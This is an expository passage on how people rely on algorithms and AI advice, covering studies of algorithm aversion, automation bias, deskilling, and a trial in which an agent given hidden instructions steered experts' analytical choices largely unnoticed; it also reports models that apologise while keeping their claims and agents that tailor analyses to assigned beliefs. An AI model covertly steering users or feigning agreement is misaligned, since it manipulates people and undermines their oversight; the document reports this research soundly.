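In 1997 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. People *use* automation when they choose to rely on it, *misuse* it when they rely on it too much, and *disuse* it when they neglect automation that would have helped them. The driver who followed her navigation system to Zagreb was misusing it. Designers and managers *abuse* automation when they automate a task without considering the people who have to work with the result.

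Researchers have traced much disuse of automated systems to false alarms. If only 1 in 100 patients has a disease, and a warning system flags 80 percent of the ill and 10 percent of the healthy, about 93 percent of its alarms will be false. A nurse who keeps checking flagged patients and finding them healthy may start ignoring the alarms, even though a flagged patient is over seven times as likely to be ill as the average patient.

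John Lee and Katrina See, who study how people work with machines, argued in a 2004 review that trust should match what a system can do. Otherwise, people may misuse the system because they trust it too much or fail to use it because they trust it too little. Trust should also vary with the system's ability on different kinds of cases. Suppose a system reads medical scans correctly for 95 percent of adults and 60 percent of children. A doctor who trusts it equally for both groups will rely on it too much for children, too little for adults, or both.

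Lee and See thought people base their trust on how well a system has performed, how it works and what its designers built it to do. When a system is opaque, people mostly lack information about how it works. Lee and See also distinguished trust from reliance. A doctor may distrust an AI and still accept its answer because she has no time to check it.

### Measuring how far people move towards advice

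Many experiments measure reliance by asking for an estimate, giving advice and then asking for a final answer. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

Weight on advice = (final answer − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

If your first guess is 100, the advice is 140 and your final answer is 120, the weight on the advice is 20/40, or 0.5. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it fully scores 1. Researchers usually keep the result between 0 and 1, so a person who moves away from the advice, from 100 to 90, also scores 0.

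The measure can't show whether the reliance was wise, because the formula doesn't include the true value. If the truth is 140, you should have moved all the way to the advice, and if it is 95, you shouldn't have moved at all. Even over many cases, the best weight depends on how accurate you and the adviser are. If neither of you tends to guess too high or too low, and your errors are independent, the best weight is *s*²/(*s*² + *a*²), where *s* is the typical size of your errors and *a* is the typical size of the adviser's. With equal errors, the best weight is 0.5. If your errors are typically 20 and the adviser's are 10, it is 400/500, or 0.8, so a weight of 0.5 would be too low.

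### Losing confidence after an error

The best-known evidence that people reject good algorithms comes from five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They used information such as test scores and interview ratings to predict how successful real students had been compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

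Some participants first made 15 predictions themselves, some saw the model make 15, some did both, and the rest did neither. All but the last group learned the right answer after each prediction. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own about ten more students, earning $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the right answer.

The model's predictions were off by about 23 percentiles on average, and the participants' by about 27. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were much less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. The result was the same when 354 other people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, and in two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people, that involved ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. In that task, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

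Of the participants in the five experiments who saw both sets of predictions, 83 percent saw the model do better. Dietvorst and his coauthors conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. A driver who leaves the usual route and gets stuck in traffic will probably excuse the mistake, but may stop using a GPS that makes the same one.

In the largest experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.75 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no predictions and 3.36 among people who had seen both kinds. Confidence in their own predictions was about 2.9 in both groups.

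Some of this loss of confidence was reasonable. People who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves and got about 2. People who had seen both kinds of prediction expected roughly half as many correct answers from the model and from themselves, so they had noticed their own mistakes too. Yet even among people who expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would, 55 percent chose it if they had seen it perform, compared with 63 percent if they hadn't. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, so an algorithm may have to seem clearly better before people will use it.

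The payment rule also affected whether people chose the model. In another experiment, people who were paid for any prediction within 20 percentiles were less likely to choose it than people who were paid only for predictions within 5. The easier target made them more confident in themselves but didn't change their confidence in the model.

### A little control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then looked for a way to keep people from rejecting the model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they told participants that a model's predictions of school students' test results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, while others could adjust them a little.

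Of the 288 people in the first experiment, 32 percent of those who couldn't change the predictions chose the model. The share was 76 percent among those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent among those who could change ten of the twenty predictions as much as they liked. In a later experiment with 816 people, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered:

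| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People who could adjust the predictions were more accurate than people who couldn't, because more of them used the model. But in an experiment on airline passengers, people who could change ten predictions by any amount did no better than people who could change none. Some of them made large changes that worsened the predictions. If an organisation wants people to use a good model, limiting the size of each adjustment seems safer than limiting the number of adjustments.

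An adjustment of 2 percentiles is tiny compared with an average error of 17.5, so people were responding to having some control rather than to being able to fix the model's mistakes. Allowing small adjustments can therefore help an organisation persuade people to use a good model, but it would presumably persuade them to use a bad one too. A cap on adjustments would also prevent the large correction needed in a broken-leg case, where a person knows a decisive fact that the model doesn't take into account.

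### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments found the opposite of aversion. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice but varied its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then received advice of 163 pounds, the average guess in an earlier study (he weighed 164). Half were told the advice came from other people, and on average they moved their guesses 30% of the way toward it. The other half were told it came from an algorithm, and they moved 45% of the way.

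The pattern was similar when participants predicted how songs would rank in the charts (a weight of 0.21 for people and 0.37 for the algorithm) and whether a stranger would find somebody attractive (0.26 and 0.38). When 119 researchers saw the materials of the attraction experiment and tried to predict its outcome, on average they wrongly expected participants to give the algorithm less weight than people.

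People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In a further test with 671 people, some received the guess of one random participant and others received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 participants. A person with no special knowledge should give a single stranger's guess a weight of about 0.5. When the advice combines 314 other guesses, her own is one of 315, so she should give the advice a weight of 314/315, or nearly 1. On average, people gave the stranger's guess a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's estimate 0.34, so they fell further short of the right weight with the algorithm.

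Experts were less open to advice. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, most of whom worked for the government. Both groups estimated the weight of a man in a photograph and gave probabilities for three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice described as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whatever its source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public who received the algorithm's advice.

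This is some evidence that expertise makes people resist algorithms, but it is better evidence that expertise makes them resist advice in general. Two of the four tasks, estimating the man's weight and the number of cars Tesla would deliver, also had nothing to do with national security. The advice wasn't always good, either. It put the chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of 2016 at 12 percent, and one did so on December 29. On that question, someone who started at 50 percent and ignored the advice did better than someone who followed it.

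### Why the experiments disagree

The two research groups' results are mostly consistent once you account for what participants could choose instead of the algorithm. Logg and her coauthors mainly compared the algorithm with anonymous strangers. When they repeated the airline task without showing anyone's earlier results, 88 percent of participants preferred the algorithm to another participant, but only 66 percent preferred it to themselves. People were more confident in their own estimates than in a stranger's, so some of the apparent distrust of algorithms is confidence in their own judgment.

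In a 2006 experiment by Marianne Promberger and Jonathan Baron, people who imagined being patients followed a doctor's recommendation about an operation more often than a computer's.

Whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes also matters. Logg's participants hadn't. Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model perform either preferred it or were about equally divided, consistent with Logg's results. Dietvorst's experiments show mainly that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, although they are often cited as evidence that people generally dislike algorithms.

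| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | Had people seen its errors? | Stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues, man's weight | Strangers | No | A chance to win $10 | More weight on the algorithm |
| Logg and colleagues, airline task | A stranger | No | Up to $1 | 88% chose the algorithm |
| Logg and colleagues, airline task | Oneself | No | Up to $1 | 66% chose the algorithm |
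| Dietvorst and colleagues, business students | Oneself or a stranger | Yes | Up to $10 | Fewer chose the model than among people who hadn't seen it |
| Promberger and Baron | A doctor | No | An imagined operation | More followed the doctor |

The type of task may explain some of the remaining differences. In 2019 the marketing researchers Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for those that seem objective. Making a task seem more objective increased trust in algorithms for that task, according to *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026). Making the algorithm seem more emotionally human helped for subjective tasks.

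Logg's attraction experiment doesn't fit this well, since whether Julia would enjoy dinner with a certain man is a highly subjective question. But the human advice in that experiment came from strangers who had never met Julia. In studies where people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to an algorithm's, the friends knew their tastes, and it isn't a bias to prefer a source that has relevant information.

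Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports a different explanation, that people accept algorithms when deciding for others but not for themselves. This can't account for the difference between Logg's results and Dietvorst's, because the business-school participants also made predictions about other people.

The effect of the stakes is the hardest to assess. In the business-school experiment, relying on their own predictions cost participants 40 cents on average. A judge or doctor has more to lose, including her reputation. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person, so a doctor could have reason to avoid a good algorithm even if she trusts it. Most evidence about serious decisions comes from imagined ones, and it conflicts. Promberger and Baron's participants preferred the doctor,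 but *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* cites work suggesting that people trust AI more as a decision becomes riskier.

Averages also hide large differences between people. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people divided about equally when choosing between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, many shifted towards it, but many others didn't change their preference.

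### Automation bias

People show automation bias when they follow an automated recommendation even though available evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as did the tourist who noticed the red signs but still cycled into an Amsterdam motorway tunnel. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. A radiologist would make this error if she overlooked a visible tumour that the AI didn't mark.

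In a simulated flying task in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people with an automated aid missed more of the events it failed to report than people who watched the instruments without an aid. People with the aid also followed its wrong instructions when the instruments contradicted them.

It is harder to say when an omission error is a failing. Suppose an AI misses a tumour in 1 of 1,000 scans, and rereading a scan takes five minutes. A radiologist who rereads every scan will spend about 83 hours for each tumour she finds that the AI missed. That may be worth it for cancer, but it would not be for spelling errors. If she rereads only some scans, she will miss a few tumours she could have seen, even though her policy may be sensible. A commission error is usually harder to defend, because the person already has the contrary evidence.

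*Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease?* describes research in which physicians were more likely to accept a correct suggested diagnosis than to reject an incorrect one. The order in which they saw correct and incorrect suggestions didn't affect how they treated later ones. Dietvorst's participants, by contrast, learned the right answer after each prediction, so they couldn't overlook the model's mistakes.

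### Doctors and a mistaken classification

Feedback doesn't always expose an algorithm's mistakes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

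In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the classification was worthless because 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whichever label they had. But the physicians treated 89 percent of the "high" patients and only 56 percent of the "low" ones. Each physician left about ten more "low" patients than "high" patients untreated, and about five fewer "low" patients recovered as a result.

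Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both groups. Their average rating was close to correct for the "low" patients, whom they had treated less often (51), but too optimistic for the "high" patients (70).

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without it, so the right rating was 0. The physicians gave the drug 68 for "high" patients and 47 for "low" ones. Multiplying their average treatment rates by the recovery rate gives roughly what a typical physician saw:

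| AI's label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| Low sensitivity | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 |

Someone who counts recoveries after treatment will remember 16 among "high" patients and 8 among "low" ones, which seems to confirm the AI's classification. To see that the drug is useless, she has to compare recovery *rates* between treated and untreated patients. Because she followed the AI, she has only about seven untreated "high" patients, and so little of the evidence that would have shown it was wrong. Judges who detain defendants have a more extreme version of this problem, since they never see what those defendants would have done if released.

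This explanation also fits a result from the second experiment, where physicians who gave the drug more often also rated it as more effective. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation can't show which caused the other.

The experiments can't show how much of the effect came from AI, because no group of physicians received the same labels from a human colleague. In an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public made the same mistake with labels that weren't described as coming from an AI. People may find it hard to unlearn a classification, whoever made it.

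The physicians were sensible to follow the labels at first. They knew nothing about the disease and had no medical histories to consult, and doctors normally have good reason to follow an established classification. It is more worrying that the average physician still believed in both the labels and a useless drug after 60 patients with immediate feedback, which few doctors get in practice.

### What people say and what they do

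Milella and Cabitza (2026) use the word "algority" for a person's tendency to treat algorithms as authorities. In the survey for *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, they asked 610 people in Italy whom they would want to judge them if they were on trial for a crime they hadn't committed, interviewing for a job that would change their lives, or applying for a mortgage. For the trial, respondents could choose judges, a jury, an AI or a combination.

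Respondents preferred arrangements that combined people with AI, such as human judges who use an AI in court. That answer sounds like the safe compromise, and it leaves open the difficult question of who should prevail when the judges and the AI disagree.

People who said they trusted automation were only slightly more willing to let AI judge them. The correlation was 0.18 for a criminal trial and 0.16 for a mortgage decision, so trust accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in answers. People who valued respect for authority more were slightly less willing to have an AI involved in the trial. Over 60 percent of respondents were under 26, and the responses were collected between November 2022 and January 2024, when most people had much less experience of AI than they do now.

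Doctors and medical students give more definite answers when asked directly about disagreement with an algorithm. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5 percent of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over a well-tested and accurate algorithm, and 8.4 percent agreed that the algorithm's should. In the studies that *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* reviews, 64 to 86 percent of doctors and trainees said that a physician who disagreed with an AI would follow her own judgement or ask a senior colleague.

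Doctors' behavior is much less uniform. The radiologists in the knee MRI study kept their own answer in 87 percent of disagreements, as these surveys would lead us to expect, but the physicians in the drug experiments mostly followed the AI. In the first of those experiments, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability made a significant difference to how they treated patients.

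Whether doctors form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer may explain much of the contrast. A survey question about disagreement applies only to a doctor who has already reached her own conclusion. The radiologists had done so because they recorded an answer before they saw the AI's. The physicians in the drug experiments saw the label first, so they had no earlier opinion for it to contradict. A doctor can sincerely intend to overrule an AI whenever she disagrees with it and still nearly always follow it, because its answer shapes her opinion from the start.

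*Nothing works without the doctor* reports interviews with doctors who had tried an AI system in an experiment. Many preferred to make their own assessment first and then use the system's recommendation to question their conclusions. But one who looked at the risk prediction first said that "it immediately gives me a direction in which I think". Doctors often went back to their own view when they could no longer follow the reasons for a recommendation.

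People also respond to signals that say little about accuracy. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked participants to watch people or AI systems make decisions and judge how confident each one was. Participants took quick answers as a sign of confidence even when they weren't, according to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*. A hospital could therefore change how much its doctors rely on an AI just by running it on a faster computer. (Conversational assistants give off many more such signals.)

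Asking doctors whether they trust an AI is therefore a poor way to find out whether they rely on it too much. A hospital would learn more by recording what doctors do when the AI turns out to be right or wrong. If the AI makes too few mistakes for that, the hospital could add test cases in which the AI's answer is known to be wrong. Airports similarly add fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice them.

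## How AI assistants change expert judgement unnoticed

A hospital can test whether doctors catch an AI's mistakes by planting wrong answers among its scan readings, because the hospital knows what the scans show. Much expert work has no agreed right answer to check against. An economist who evaluates a farming programme has to decide whether to measure crops per hectare or crops per dollar spent, and she could defend either choice. If an AI assistant steers her towards one, she hasn't made a mistake, so a test that counts mistakes would miss the AI's influence.

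A risk score gives a judge one number to compare with her own view. An AI assistant can also argue for its answer, reply to objections and do the work that follows. An AI *agent*, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, may write all the code for an analysis and describe the options the expert chooses from. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

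Studies of over-reliance normally count how often people accept wrong recommendations, which requires knowing the right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin avoided this requirement by deciding with a coin flip which of two reasonable options an agent would favour, then checking how often people chose that option. If the agent had no influence, people would choose the favoured option about half the time, whatever their own preferences.

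### A trial with a hidden coin flip

The trial involved 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention caused. Each spent about an hour working with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

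Hidden instructions told the agent which option to favour on each decision. It had to argue honestly, without distorting the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the options, and OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* gives the results for each of the four analytical decisions:

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
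|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| Comparison method | Adjusted levels of productivity, or changes over time | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only enrolled farms | 81% |

Such choices can decide the result. Suppose the programme raised yield per hectare by 6 percent and operating costs by 4 percent. Yield per dollar would then rise by only about 2 percent. The cooperative's threshold was an improvement of 3 to 4 percent, so the programme would pass on yield per hectare but fail on yield per dollar.

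On average, participants chose an option about 86 percent of the time when the agent argued for it and about 14 percent of the time when the agent argued for the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. Participants who had taken a side before the agent made its case switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6 percent of the time when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

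The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54 percent of participants recommended expansion, compared with 36 percent when it favoured ending it. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis, which adjusted for participants' characteristics (p = 0.069). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which reach significance more easily than the usual two-sided tests when the effect is in the predicted direction.

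By that stage participants had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, which left less room for argument. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, predictions based only on the agent's randomly assigned leans were right for 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent may therefore have influenced the recommendation mostly through decisions that looked technical.

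This influence was hard to see afterwards. When participants were asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent ever mentioned the agent. The 52 percent who rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's had been influenced by the agent about as much as the rest had.

The 15 percent figure doesn't prove that the others were unaware of the influence. People normally justify a choice by giving their reasons, not where they heard them, and participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. But someone reading only these justifications couldn't have known how much the agent contributed. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

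Experts failed to notice outside influence on their judgement long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices that estate agents and students saw before valuing a property. The asking price swayed the estate agents as much as it swayed the students. The students admitted that it had influenced them, while most of the estate agents insisted that they had relied on the property's features and their own judgement.

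The trial used one task, and the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's leans to measure their effect, so an ordinary assistant may have less influence. They registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which hardly matters for an effect of 72 points but is another reason for caution about the final recommendation. No group received the same arguments from a human colleague, so the trial can't show how much of the influence is particular to AI.

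Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used one, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. These differences are large, but the 11 were less experienced on average and weren't randomly assigned to work alone, so the study can't show whether the analysts who used an agent would have done better without one.

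### Whether following a good argument is deference

TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's autonomy. Deference means adopting an answer because of its source, so an analyst who is persuaded by a good case for yield per hectare isn't deferring. She hasn't lost any accuracy, since both options were defensible. If she had no preference, accepting the agent's suggestion was a sensible way to save time.

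The objection is right about the word, but the coin flip still determined most of these decisions. If it had landed the other way, most participants would have chosen the other option, probably for equally good reasons. The agent made the best honest case for one option, and nobody made the case for the other. A sound argument can still be a poor basis for choosing if you haven't considered an equally sound argument for the alternative.

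The trial doesn't show which people were convinced by the agent's arguments and which deferred to it. A further experiment could have the agent argue equally well for both options and then recommend one. People who respond to arguments should then divide more evenly between the options, while people who defer should still choose the one the agent recommends.

It also matters who should make the choice. Whether a cooperative should care more about output per hectare or per dollar depends partly on what its members want, so statistical skill alone can't settle it. The cooperative might accept a hired expert's view because she has talked to the farmers, but it has no such reason to accept a preference that the agent picked up in training. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* quotes the researchers' warning that AI preferences nobody chose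 could shape policy and research.

### Giving an answer instead of saying "I don't know"

An assistant can also influence whether people answer a question at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could consult an AI model. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, and a model that nearly always got them wrong.

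In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In later experiments, some groups earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining. In one of these experiments people could choose whether to see the AI's answer, and in another it appeared automatically.

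| AI advice | Payment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have accepted a wrong answer from the AI when they knew the right one or could have worked it out. They were also much more confident. In the experiment that measured this, when there was no payment, confidence averaged 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

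Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if you are more than 50 percent likely to be right. When people could ask an AI for advice, they answered 16 percent of the questions correctly and 76 percent wrongly. That works out at a loss of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without the AI. Payment made people ask the AI for advice less often and answer more accurately, so they were able to use their own judgement when they had a reason to. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without the AI.

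Whether delegation is sensible depends on what people can know beforehand, and the participants had no reason to expect an AI that failed on nearly every question. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. Someone who believes an assistant is right three times out of four should answer, and should feel about 75 percent confident. The experiments show how much people's willingness to answer depends on that belief, and how poor the results are when it is false.

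The participants were members of the public answering film trivia, and the researchers haven't tested what happens when the AI is usually right. Several stronger models often answered most of these questions correctly, although all of them failed on the hardest one. With a better assistant, it could be an improvement if people said "I don't know" less often. For professionals, the danger is in cases where withholding judgement is useful. For example, a fluent answer could make another test seem unnecessary to a doctor who would otherwise have ordered it before deciding.

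### Displayed reasoning and polite disagreement

Many AI models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This lets them do more computation and often improves their accuracy. Some products show users this text, while others show a summary written by a smaller model or just a label such as "evaluating".

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that displays of reasoning can raise a system's perceived authority. Text in which a model seems to reconsider an assumption resembles a person deliberating, so users start to see the system as capable of judgement. Most people can deliberate, but few are trusted to calculate a drug dose. To defer to a system, users must also believe that it knows more than they do, and decades of publicity about machines that outperform humans have encouraged this belief.

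The reasoning steps a model displays may not match the process that produced its answer. The paper cites research in which people trusted an AI more when it gave an apparent explanation, even though the explanation's content was random. It recommends actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons. The paper argues from other studies, though, and doesn't measure how much a chain of thought adds to people's trust.

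The recommendation is also too broad. If an assistant shows a calculation, an analyst can check each line, and a valid calculation supports its result whether or not the model arrived at it that way. Displayed reasoning is more misleading when the reader can't check the steps, or when checking them isn't enough. An analyst in the farming trial could have checked every argument for yield per hectare, found nothing wrong, and still not seen the case for yield per dollar.

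An expert might test an assistant by disagreeing with it, but she would learn little from its reply. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* describes how 14 models responded to 2,310 scripted challenges, such as "That's completely false" or "Your reasoning is flawed". The models apologised to the user, praised them or otherwise sided with them in 85 percent of cases, but kept their original claim in 65 percent. Even when a model explicitly apologised, it kept its claim 59 percent of the time. An expert who reads "you raise an excellent point" may therefore think the assistant has taken her objection into account when its position hasn't changed.

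Models differ widely in how readily they back down when challenged. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 percent of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 percent. The challenges contained no new evidence, so they gave no good reason to abandon a correct answer. But some models almost always stand by their claims, so an expert can't treat this as a sign that a claim is well founded. In health advice, 57 percent of replies referred the user to someone else, often a doctor, which is little help to users who are doctors themselves.

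An AI model labelled these replies, and it can misjudge whether a claim has changed. When choosing among "maintained", "modified", "abandoned" and "replaced", it agreed with a human annotator on 71 percent of a sample. Two human annotators agreed on 69 percent, so most of the difficulty seems to come from the categories.

### Losing a skill or never learning it

Assistants may also change what experts can do without them. The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI for detecting polyps. Their paper, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, covers 19 endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. It compares how often they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

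| Period | AI used? | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The researchers mainly compare the two rows without AI. Detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5), which would fit endoscopists becoming less attentive or less practised once an AI was marking polyps for them. In a comment published with the study, the gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad called it the first real-world clinical evidence of such deskilling.

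But the study was observational, and the AI's arrival wasn't the only change. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that a heavier workload could have left the endoscopists tired or short of time. The patients may also have differed. The last row of the table is another reason for caution. Detection *with* the AI was also lower than it had been before the AI arrived, although such tools usually raise detection in trials. Weaker skills could explain that, but so could fatigue or a different mix of patients. A stronger test would give the AI to a random half of the endoscopists for some months and then compare how both halves perform without it.

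In a randomised trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin at Anthropic, 52 mostly junior software developers used an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on it. Those with the assistant scored 50 percent on average, and the others scored 67 percent. UT Austin's *What Anthropic's Coding Study Should Make Every IT Leader Think Twice* attributes the 17-point gap to how the developers used the assistant, since those who asked it for explanations learned more than those who had it write the code. That is plausible, but the developers chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

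Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Few people mind being worse at long division than their grandparents, because a calculator is nearly always available and right. The loss matters more when the system can fail, or when the expert's job is to catch its mistakes. A doctor can improve on an accurate system only if she overrides it very selectively. If her own judgement gets worse, her overrides may start to do harm without her noticing, because the AI still gets most of her cases right.

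A longer-term concern is that automation could reduce the supply of future experts. Novices have traditionally learned by doing routine work, which is the easiest work to automate. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* reports a warning that automating routine research could weaken the training of scientists. Rousse and Scapini, writing in the *Journal of Expertise*, propose rebuilding apprenticeship so that novices use AI under human mentors and still form judgements from their own experience. They describe their proposal as exploratory.

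### Many experts and one model

An assistant's influence on one analyst may be harmless if other analysts make different choices, but it is more serious if they all use the same model. Suppose ten research teams evaluate similar farming programmes using a model that favours yield per hectare as strongly as the agents in the trial favoured their assigned options. Eight or nine of the teams will probably choose that measure. A government reading their reports would see near-agreement among independent experts and could easily take it as evidence that the measure is the right one. The experts' own accounts wouldn't correct this impression, because most wouldn't mention the model.

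Some evidence suggests that AI agents are less uniform than in this example. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), OpenAI's agent Codex chose as wide a range of methods as human research teams had used for the same question, and Claude Code chose a wider one. Both agents reached broadly the same conclusions as the human teams. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) describes a paper by Serafin Grundl in which agents and economists also produced similar median estimates. The agents' estimates varied considerably from run to run, but the economists produced extreme estimates more often.

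These studies cover agents working alone, and variation between their runs doesn't make any single recommendation better reasoned. If an agent uses yield per hectare in one session and yield per dollar in the next, the research field will have a healthy mix of methods, but each team's result may still depend on which session it happened to get.

The variety in agents' analyses can also disappear when someone gives the agents a view to support. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents tried several ways of analysing the data, then tended to choose a final analysis that fitted the beliefs researchers had assigned them. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* found that slanted instructions could reverse one agent's final verdict while hardly changing its statistical estimates, so a reviewer who checked only the estimates would have missed the effect.

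The same study gives some reason to check work with a different company's model. When both agents received the same slanted instructions, their choices on 193 modelling decisions shifted in unrelated ways (a correlation of −0.03). Another company's agent might therefore expose assumptions that the first agent would repeat in a second session. But the comparison covered only two agents, and models trained on much the same text may share assumptions that it couldn't detect.

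Peer review might not catch a shared assumption if the reviewers use AI too. Musgrave wrote *The Machine Starts* in response to a paper by Gary King and Steven Worthington claiming that language models can outperform human reviewers. Musgrave describes the worry that automated review would lock in whatever views dominated a discipline when it was introduced. Human reviewers also favour familiar methods, but they retire, and their successors may disagree with them.

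Turner suggests instructing an agent to state each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This would supply the argument missing from the farming trial, but the agent could still make its favoured option sound better. A more thorough remedy is to run every reasonable version of the analysis, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. Four decisions with two options each give 16 versions, and an agent can run them all quickly. If 15 of the 16 put the farming programme above the cooperative's threshold, the agent's preferences made little difference to the result. If only eight do, the cooperative needs to know that before it decides, and its members can say which measure of productivity they care about.

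## What crowds, markets and public review add

When ten research teams use the same AI model and agree, the value of their agreement depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Whether a crowd can know more than any of its members also depends on this kind of overlap.

### The jury theorem and the diversity identity

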